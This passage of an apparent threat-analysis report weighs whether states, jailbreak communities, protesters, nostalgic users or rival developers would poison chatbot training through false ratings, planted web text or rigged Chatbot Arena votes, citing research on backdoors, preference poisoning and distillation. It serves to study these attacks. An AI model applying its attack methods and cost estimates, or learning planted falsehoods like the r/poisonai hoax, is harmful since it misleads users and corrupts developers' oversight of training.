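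Changing a model's weights is better suited to a state's longer-term aims. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* notes that Russian media emphasise who actually controls territory in Ukraine, while Ukrainian media emphasise the borders that other countries recognise. A model has seen both descriptions many times, and ratings work best on what it already tends to write, so a government might succeed in making one description slightly more common. It matters little to the government whether the change arrives this year or next, because people will still be asking about the border in ten years. However, the other side could cancel out the effect with its own campaign.

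### Would a state keep going?

States seem the most likely attackers to persist for years, and some already have. Pravda's sites were running by early 2023 and still covering Armenian politics in June 2026. States also have little to fear from the law. Foreign courts rarely punish governments for propaganda, and an American firm can legally promote a foreign government if it registers. Individuals take more risk, but their employers can reward them for it. The EU sanctioned Dougan in December 2025 for running a network of fake websites, and Russia gave him a medal the same month, according to The Ukrainian Week.

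Measuring the result would be much harder than waiting for it. Under its contract, Clock Tower X is judged by "sentiment movement" among the people it reaches, the Washington Examiner reports. Suppose a successful poisoning campaign changed 50,000 answers a month for a year, and every answer persuaded a different American. Those 600,000 people would be about 0.2% of the country's adults. A typical survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so it could not detect the change. If only one answer in a hundred persuaded someone, which is more realistic, almost no survey could detect the effect.

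A contractor in this position will naturally report what it can count, such as impressions, articles and websites. Half a million words in nine days sounds impressive whether or not a chatbot uses them. Alyukov and colleagues note that Russian disinformation campaigns often exaggerate their influence, partly to justify their budgets. Officials who approved the spending may not want to examine the results too closely either. Unlike a spammer, who eventually has to stop if the spam earns nothing, a government contractor can continue for as long as the budget lasts, so the survival of a network like Pravda is poor evidence that it works.

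The same incentives favour publishing over submitting false ratings, because false ratings leave a contractor with nothing to show an official. No government is known to have submitted false ratings to a chatbot, although only the developer would be likely to notice if one did.

Governments can also pressure developers within their reach, which is usually a better way to influence their own citizens. An official can demand a particular answer, check that the chatbot gives it and fine the company if it doesn't. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) examines how authoritarian control of information reappears in the questions models refuse to answer. Democracies also take an interest in the answers models give. The US Federal Trade Commission has proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems, and FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the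 Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) responds to it.

Regulation gives a government little control over models that foreign companies build for foreign users. The United States, where many of the leading developers are based, has the least need to poison a model secretly. Russia and Israel want to persuade people who mostly use American chatbots, but cannot give orders to the companies that make them. China can regulate its own developers but not American ones, which may be why it pays for both censorship at home and propaganda abroad.

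## Would jailbreak communities, protesters or pranksters do it?

Some people manipulate AI systems for amusement, as a protest, or to get answers that a model refuses to give, without expecting to earn anything. They may not need a budget, because the $530 to $10,600 estimated for a campaign of false ratings was entirely for fake accounts and the labour of rating, and volunteers provide their own accounts and labour for free. If 500 people each rated ten answers, they would match the smaller campaign in about ten minutes. A developer would also find it hard to tell their accounts from anyone else's, because they would be real accounts with ordinary histories.

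Volunteers can enjoy taking part even if the model's weights never change, so a campaign is easy to start. It is harder to keep going, because a joke may stop being funny long before the next model comes out.

### Tay and the CNN app

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American, on Twitter in March 2016 and told people Tay would learn from talking to them. Some users set out to make it say racist things, and within hours it was posting them. Microsoft blamed "a coordinated effort by some users", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Microsoft withdrew Tay about 16 hours after launch and apologised.

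It is hard to say how much Tay learned. Many of its worst posts were copies of sentences that users had asked it to repeat. eWeek distinguishes these from later posts that Tay composed itself, but even those could have come from the text Microsoft had used to build Tay, or from the conversation it was having at the time. Microsoft did not publish enough about the design to show whether anything users taught Tay carried over into its conversations with other people. Tay is therefore weak evidence about poisoning, but it does show that pranksters are attracted by results that appear within minutes and that everyone on Twitter can see.

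In 2017, according to Bursztein, a group of users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, left thousands of one-star ratings on CNN's app to push it down the rankings in Apple's and Google's app stores. The smaller poisoning campaign needs 5,000 ratings, so pranksters with no budget have already produced false ratings on roughly that scale. Bursztein does not say how long the 4chan campaign lasted or whether the app's ranking fell.

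Participants gained nothing exclusive in either case, since anyone who disliked CNN could enjoy seeing its rating drop. That hardly mattered when taking part took each person a few minutes. Keeping people involved would be harder with a chatbot. An app's rating is public and changes as the votes come in, but only the developer sees a thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer, and the pranksters would see no result for months. Cursor's five-hour cycle would give them a result within a day, though far fewer people would see a coding tool misbehave than saw Tay do so.

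### The size and organisation of jailbreak communities

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. People who collect jailbreaks have a more practical reason than pranksters to want a different model, and there are many of them. The forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak had over 229,000 users when Reddit banned it in December 2025, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). The Star (2025), apparently describing the same ban, reports that users had been trading ways to make Google's Gemini alter the clothing in photographs of women, and that Reddit acted after the magazine Wired alerted it.

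Most members of a large forum only read it. If 1% of those users had each submitted ten ratings, they would have produced about 23,000, several times what the smaller campaign needs but less than a quarter of what the larger one needs.

The groups that work together seem to be much smaller. *Do Anything Now* (2023) sorted jailbreak prompts from several sites into 131 clusters of similar wording. About 91% of the clusters contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, two accounts shared the prompts in each of these small clusters over 42 days, compared with 24 accounts over 208 days for the larger clusters. Revising a prompt for that long is a sustained effort, but each person could see at once whether a new version worked and needed nobody else's help.

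More recent figures suggest that jailbreaking has no single centre. *PrompTrend* (2025) found that 42.9% of the jailbreaks it tracked first appeared on Discord, a chat service made up of separate groups, so banning one Reddit forum does not remove the people or their prompts. It also found that most of the jailbreaks failed, with success rates of 2.8% for those from Discord, 2.1% for those from Reddit and 1.3% for those from the code-sharing site GitHub. Members therefore have some reason to want a model that refuses less. But they lose only a few seconds when a prompt fails, and would lose months of work if a poisoning campaign did.

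Many of these people would not want a weaker model. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), an interview study of people who attack language models, found that curiosity, fun and concern about the technology motivated them. Some also mentioned social credit, and about 100,000 people saw one participant's ChatGPT rewrite of a rap song in the style of the *Canterbury Tales*. Others wanted to expose risks so that developers would keep them out of future systems, and planting a risk would defeat that purpose. A model that refused nothing would also spoil jailbreaking for people who treat it as a game.

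### A weakness that everyone could use

The remaining people simply want the content, and they could in principle get it by manipulating the model. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) showed that poisoned ratings can weaken a model's refusals, although this was harder than planting the narrower weaknesses that earlier researchers had studied.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* that falsifying 0.3% of the preference labels in a safety dataset was enough for their attack to succeed nearly every time, and that none of the defences they tried worked reliably. Their attackers could choose which labels to change, which an ordinary user cannot do. The researchers tested the model that scores answers during preference tuning, so the result does not show how a finished chatbot would behave.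 They point out that some users may sincerely prefer more harmful answers. Such users can press thumbs-down on every refusal without coordinating with anyone, so developers already have to stop these ratings from weakening their models' refusals.

An organised campaign would run into free riding. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $10 for a chatbot that refused less, and a campaign of 100,000 ratings would have a one in five chance of producing one. Each person would give ten ratings, which would take ten minutes, worth about 80 cents at $5 an hour, and could expect a benefit worth $2. They would all gain if they all took part. But one person's ratings would be only 0.01% of the total, so they would barely affect the campaign's chance of success. Someone who did nothing would save the 80 cents and still get the chatbot if the campaign succeeded.

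The organiser would also have to recruit thousands of people without the developer finding out, which is difficult because the developer's staff and journalists can read any large public forum. A developer that saw the plan could discard the ratings or add a test for that weakness. If the campaign succeeded anyway, members would post about it, because they earn status by sharing discoveries, and the developer would then repair the model. In the payoff condition, this makes *D*, the number of months the change lasts, very small. A small group that kept the weakness secret could use it for longer, but it would have to supply all the ratings itself and give up the status it would gain by sharing.

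People who want content that models refuse to produce also have quicker ways to get it. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) examines online communities that make sexual images of real people without their consent. Models that anyone can download and jailbroken versions of general-purpose models were prominent topics in the 4chan thread it studied. On Reddit, most of the tools people shared were commercial apps, and the apps' promoters did most of the sharing. Someone who can download a model that does what they want has little reason to spend months changing ChatGPT. The 4chan group shows that such communities can last, since its members start a new thread whenever the old one fills up, but they get something from each visit without waiting months.

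### Poison Fountain and r/poisonai

Protesters have a clearer reason to target the weights, because many of them object to the training itself. Poison Fountain, which launched in early 2026, tries to trick AI companies' web crawlers (programs that collect pages) into gathering text that will make the companies' models worse. Futurism reports that its members work for major American AI companies, but the claim comes from a single source who spoke to another outlet, The Register.

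The project's website produces pages of code that look correct at first glance. According to a blog post on bubbles.town, the project's supporters want to serve crawlers one terabyte of this material a day by the end of 2026. At about four characters per token, that would be 250 billion tokens a day, or 10 trillion in 40 days, the amount assumed earlier for training a commercial model. But the terabyte is only a target, and it would count the same text again each time another crawler collected it.

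Crawlers do collect rubbish. Slides from a meeting of the IETF, which sets technical standards for the internet, describe an experimental website that generates pages of filler and has served more than 600 million requests from bots. But a developer may discard a fetched page before training, and a page of code is fairly easy to check because software can run it.

An unaffiliated plugin, *Discourse Poison Fountain*, makes it easier to join in by adding the poisoned pages to forums built with the Discourse software. By default it also lists those pages in robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which parts of a site to skip, so only crawlers that ignore the file will collect them. This gives the forum's owner a benefit that others only partly share, since a developer that wants to avoid the poison may leave that forum alone. The plugin also requires little sustained effort. It fetches new material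 at least once a day, so the owner can install it, lose interest and still be contributing a year later.

The Reddit group r/poisonai is more playful and invents news stories for AI systems to repeat. In June 2026 its members wrote that Vice President JD Vance had bitten Donald Trump and given him rabies, and that both had died. The search engine DuckDuckGo then stated in its AI answers that Trump was dead. In *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, Dellinger (2026) blames both the campaign and the AI's tendency to invent connections between sources.

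DuckDuckGo uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, and there is no sign that the hoax changed their weights. The false answers appeared within weeks of the supposed deaths, which suggests that they came from search results. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that the error appeared to have been fixed by August.

The group had 46,000 followers by then, although it had existed only since January. If about one in five of them submitted ten false ratings each, they could supply enough ratings for the larger campaign. But they already have a method that produces a funny screenshot and news coverage within weeks, and false ratings would produce neither. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group because its posts are clearly satire. A developer could leave the whole forum out of its training data, although members could still post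 elsewhere.

### Damaging a model and steering it

Damaging a model takes less precision than steering it. The mattress company gains only if the chatbot learns to recommend its mattress, so everything it plants has to support that recommendation. Protesters who want to sabotage a model gain from any wrong answer, so one can post broken code while another posts false history. They don't need to coordinate or check what the model has learned.

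They still need a great deal of text. If 10,000 posts each contain a different mistake, the model trains on each mistake only once, along with many pages that get the subject right. The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments were enough because they all taught the same response to one rare trigger phrase. Press coverage may have led protesters to overestimate what a few pages can do. Nolan (2025) reported the finding under the headline *A small amount of bad data can 'poison' even the largest AI*, but the experiments probably used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

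Widespread damage would also be easier to detect than a slight preference for a mattress. If a new model wrote noticeably worse code, the developer's ordinary tests would probably reveal it before release. The developer could then remove the bad data and train again, or keep the old model running.

That could still count as a success for a protester, because filtering and retraining cost money. Nightshade, a free tool that University of Chicago researchers released in 2024, makes changes to images that people can hardly see but that teach an image generator the wrong thing. The researchers say they want to make training on unlicensed pictures expensive enough that companies will pay artists instead. They reported 250,000 downloads in the first five days, though downloads don't show how many artists used it. Nightshade targets image generators, so its popularity is evidence of artists' motives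 but not of a threat to chatbots.

No published measurement appears to show that Poison Fountain or Nightshade has damaged a deployed commercial model. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that AI companies' filtering makes their models hard to poison, and that specialised systems in places such as hospitals and banks are in greater danger because they often learn from less data with fewer checks. If so, protesters may do the most harm to organisations they did not mean to attack.

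Protesters should be tempted to free ride too, since every opponent of AI would benefit from a damaged model whether or not they helped damage it. But some people will make sacrifices for a shared cause because they think it is right. Stuff (2026) compares data poisoning to civil disobedience, including the bus boycott that followed Rosa Parks' refusal to give up a seat. Tens of thousands of Black residents kept it going for 13 months, but they could see the empty buses, and the bus company could not hide its losses. Someone who poisons web pages cannot see whether a developer has used them, so protesters may find it harder to stay committed unless software does the poisoning for them.

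### People who miss a retired model

Some users want an old model back. In August 2025 OpenAI moved everyone in ChatGPT to GPT-5 and removed the option to choose earlier models, including GPT-4o, whose sycophantic update it had withdrawn in April. 404 Media describes distressed users, including one who said an earlier model had been their only friend. People campaigned for GPT-4o's return under the hashtag #keep4o, and their public complaints led OpenAI to restore it for paying subscribers within days, faster than any poisoning campaign could have worked.

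OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026. It is unclear whether any of its admirers have organised to recreate its personality in a newer model through ratings or online text. It would help them that ratings can shift a model's tone and that they already talk to the chatbot every day. If 1,000 of them rated 20 answers a day for two months, they would submit 1.2 million ratings, or about 12% of the ten million assumed earlier for one update cycle. If the developer counted only ten ratings from each account, their contribution would fall to 10,000.

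A person who presses thumbs-down because the new model seems cold is giving an honest opinion, and a thousand people who agree to do so may all be sincere, so it would be hard to call this an attack. Their motive could also outlast a prankster's, because they miss the old model every time they use the new one. They might also influence training by accident. People post their favourite chatbot conversations online, and a developer that later trains on those pages would be training the new model on examples of how the old one talked.

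If the manipulation worked, everyone who used the chatbot would get the warmer personality, including people who found GPT-4o irritating. An admirer of GPT-4o can get much of the same benefit by describing its personality in the chatbot's saved instructions. The imitation may be imperfect, but it starts with the next conversation, and the user can keep adjusting it.

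## Would rival AI developers do it?

AI developers know how preference tuning works, can test an attack on their own models first, and could easily pay for a campaign of false ratings. A developer might want to make a rival's model worse so that customers leave it, or make the rival's chatbot recommend the developer's own products. It might also want to raise its own model in public rankings, which customers and investors consult. Manipulating a ranking doesn't change any model's weights, but researchers have studied it much more closely than the other two aims.

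### False reports against competitors

People have tried to use Google's reporting tools against their competitors. Bursztein reproduces a black-market post discussing how to "use Google" to take out a competitor. The post does not offer this as a service, and Bursztein does not say whether anyone acted on it. A false report can quickly hurt a particular business if Google removes its page or app. False ratings of a rival's chatbot would work much more slowly, if at all.

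Bursztein also describes attackers who gave fake likes to legitimate content, either to cover their tracks or to get its innocent owner punished. An AI developer could similarly frame a rival by submitting obviously false votes in the rival's favour. Cheating that favours a company is therefore weak evidence that the company did it.

### Who gains when a rival's model gets worse

Suppose five developers split a market equally, and one of them poisons another's ratings. If the attack works, 100,000 customers leave the damaged model, and each is worth $200 in profit to the developer they move to. The other four developers, including the attacker, gain 25,000 customers each, worth $5 million. If the attack has a one in five chance of working, the attacker's expected gain is $1 million. The three developers that did nothing have a combined expected gain of $3 million.

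A campaign of false ratings might cost only $10,600, but the attacker also bears all the legal risk. If the attacker has a 1% chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost $200 million in damages and lost business, the expected penalty is $2 million. The attack would then lose about $1 million on average.

With *n* equal developers, the attacker gains only 1/(*n* − 1) of what the victim loses. In a market with two developers, the attacker would gain all of it, so its expected gain would rise to $4 million and the same attack would make a profit of about $2 million.

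Real customers do not divide equally among rival developers. A programmer who gives up on one coding model will probably switch to the closest substitute, so the makers of the two best coding models may face something like a two-firm market even if dozens of others exist. However, 100,000 lost customers is a generous assumption, because the victim would probably notice and repair such serious damage quickly.

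### Recommendations from a rival's chatbot

A developer that got a rival's chatbot to recommend its products would keep most of the benefit. Suppose people ask the chatbot a million questions a month about which AI tool to use. With the same inputs as in the mattress example, but $200 profit per customer, the expected return is $60,000. That would easily cover the cost of the ratings, but not a $2 million expected penalty.

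A start-up has less to lose from exposure and might find $60,000 tempting. But false ratings work best for names the model already mentions, which favours large developers, who have the most to lose. The victim's staff also have an obvious interest in what their chatbot says about competitors, so they are likely to check.

### Rigging votes on Chatbot Arena

The best-known public ranking is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one. Arena then reveals the models' names. It calculates each model's score from the votes using the Bradley–Terry method, which chooses the scores that best fit the results. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by ten points should win about 51.4% of their comparisons. Scores near the top can be very close, so a small number of false votes may change the order.

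Someone rigging a voting-based leaderboard has to know which model wrote each answer. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, found that simple software could usually recognise a chosen model from its wording, with an accuracy above 95% on the best questions. They then simulated an attack using about 1.7 million real votes, without touching the live site. The simulated attacker voted only when the software detected the chosen model.

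| Change in rank | False votes | Battles entered |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 1st to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |
| 3rd to 4th | 3,125 | 196,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

An attacker who votes only in battles that include its chosen model spends most of its effort waiting for that model to appear. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang et al., 2025) describes a way to use the other battles too. Suppose the chosen model has often beaten model A. A false vote for A against a third model raises A's score, which makes the chosen model's earlier wins over A count for more. In an idealised simulation, 20,000 votes raised a model by about four places when the attacker manipulated only that model's battles, and by about ten when it manipulated every battle. The models in that test were mostly far from the top,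 where a few places matter less to customers.

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, report much smaller numbers. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, they could change the top model by reversing three votes or adding nine. But an outsider can't reverse other people's votes or choose which models meet. If Arena paired the set's 64 models at random, an outsider would need about 18,000 attempts to get nine battles between one particular pair. The result also depends on how close the leaders are. In a set of 3,355 votes from another comparison, the researchers had to reverse 46 votes to change the top model, and they could not change it by adding votes within their limit of 5% of the data.

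### What defences add to the cost

Huang and colleagues put the cost of an attack on an undefended site at $440, nearly all of it for collecting sample answers to train the software. With defences, they calculate the cost as

(accounts needed × price per account) + (battles × cost per battle) + cost of the software

If Arena allowed each account ten battles, moving a model from second place to first would take 4,500 accounts. At the prices used earlier, $0.26 an account and $0.08 for the labour of each rating, the attack would cost about $5,200. Arena could raise the cost by requiring a login or a phone number, or by lowering the limit.

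Arena could also reject questions that someone has used before. Huang and colleagues estimate that training the software on each new question would add about $2.20 per battle, or $99,000 for the same move. This estimate may be too high, because Min and colleagues' software still worked on questions it had not been trained on. A developer promoting its own model may not need such software, because it can record every answer its model gives and look for a match.

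Detecting suspicious voters has had mixed results. In Min and colleagues' simulations, suspending accounts that kept repeating the same vote removed 80% of the gain from one simple attack. Discarding votes for unlikely winners was less effective, and the best attacks still gained six or seven places. Huang and colleagues found that cheaters could evade a statistical test by voting in line with the public ranking whenever their target model wasn't in the matchup. Publishing a slightly inaccurate ranking would expose these cheaters, but it would also mislead everyone else.

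Even $99,000 is little to a large developer, so the risk of exposure is probably the stronger deterrent. Arena told Huang and colleagues in January 2025 that it did not know of any attempts to manipulate its ranking. Since then, it has had more reason to worry about people outside the AI companies. Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target* (2026) describes a betting market that will pay out according to which company leads Arena's text ranking at noon, Eastern Time, on 31 December 2026. A gambler who manipulated the ranking could profit even if Arena corrected it that afternoon.

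### Better scores without false votes

Developers can also raise their scores without rigging votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on Arena in the month before it released Llama 4. A developer that tests many versions can publish only the best score, which is partly due to luck. If 27 equally good versions were each scored with a typical random error of ten points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average.

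Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with Meta on Arena. Arena responded that it would state explicitly that every developer may test several versions. Under its April 2026 policy, it marks the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until the model has collected enough new votes after release. This should remove the part of the score that came from luck, but a developer can still choose the version that voters like best.

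Meta also entered a version of Llama 4 that differed from the one it released. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". A developer that can win votes by customizing a model this way has less reason to pay for fake ones.

### When a vote could reach the weights

Rigging the ranking changes a model only if its developer trains on the votes. Arena gives developers the conversations from tests of their unreleased models to help them improve those models, and it publishes some of its data. Singh and colleagues say developers collect the results of battles as well as the questions.

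Developers have a reason to train on Arena data. When Singh and colleagues increased its share of a model's training data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made of similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some of that gain may reflect the tastes of Arena's voters more than general ability, but it would still help a developer that wanted a higher rank.

In Huang and colleagues' simulation, the 557 votes that pushed the leading model into second place would have made up 3.7% of all the votes on that model. Baumgärtner and colleagues changed a model's answers with a similar share of poisoned data, but all of it concerned one target. Votes against everything a model writes have no such target, so they might make its training less effective but would not teach it a particular fault. To teach it one, the attacker would have to vote consistently against something specific,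 such as code that includes a security check, and hope that the rival trained on those votes.

### Copying a rival is more useful

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. They can also distill a rival's model without permission, and they benefit directly from doing so. Anthropic says competitors can gain powerful abilities this way with a fraction of the time and money needed to develop them independently.

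Anthropic named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax as the three Chinese companies behind the 24,000 fraudulent accounts it found. If the allegations are right, each company found its own campaign worth paying for, without waiting for the others. The accounts would have cost about $6,200 at $0.26 each, and the 16 million exchanges would have cost another $800,000 if each cost five cents. A developer could evidently afford to submit false ratings on the same scale.

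But a company that is copying a rival's model has good reasons not to damage it. The company would be training its own model on worse answers, and its false ratings might help the rival find the accounts it was using.

The accusations continued through 2026. Kobie (2026), in *What is AI distillation?*, reported in September that the United States had accused Chinese firms of "aggressively" copying leading models. At the end of that month, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation, active since early July, to extract its models' protected reasoning. Protected reasoning is the record a model makes while working through a task. OpenAI withholds it from users because it could help others reproduce the model's abilities. The operators got it by manipulating their conversations with the models, not by breaking into a database. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI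 accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, identifies the accused company as Moonshot.

These allegations come from competitors, who benefit if governments restrict Chinese companies. Still, the activity that American developers say they are finding is copying. Copying may not even require fake accounts, because a developer could buy other people's conversations with a model. Martindale (2026) says in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that this is harder to stop than direct attacks.

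Copying may also be legally safer than sabotage. Karim (2026) argues in *Stealing the mind of a machine* that distillation may not infringe copyright if nobody owns the copyright in a model's answers. It can still break a developer's terms of service, as Anthropic says these campaigns did. But a company accused of copying can say that it was trying to build a better product, while a company that had submitted thousands of false ratings to a rival would struggle to find an innocent explanation.

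### Rivalry between the United States and China

A government might value sabotage more than any one company would. Suppose two of the five developers are Chinese and three are American. A Chinese developer that damages an American one gains a quarter of the lost customers, but China's government could count both Chinese companies' gains, which add up to half. If the government mainly wanted to slow American AI, it could count the whole loss as a benefit. As with propaganda, it would also have less to fear from the courts than a company would.

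If Chinese companies are copying American models, damaging those models would also hurt several of them at once. A proven attack could lead to restrictions on all Chinese companies, including uninvolved ones. Relations are already tense, and Martindale reports that China has threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese AI models. National rivalry therefore makes sabotage more attractive mainly to a government that expects its own developers to do without American models.

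There appears to be no publicly known case of one AI developer poisoning another's feedback. A victim might keep quiet, but Anthropic and OpenAI have both publicised campaigns to copy their models, and they would have much the same reasons to publicise sabotage if they found it.
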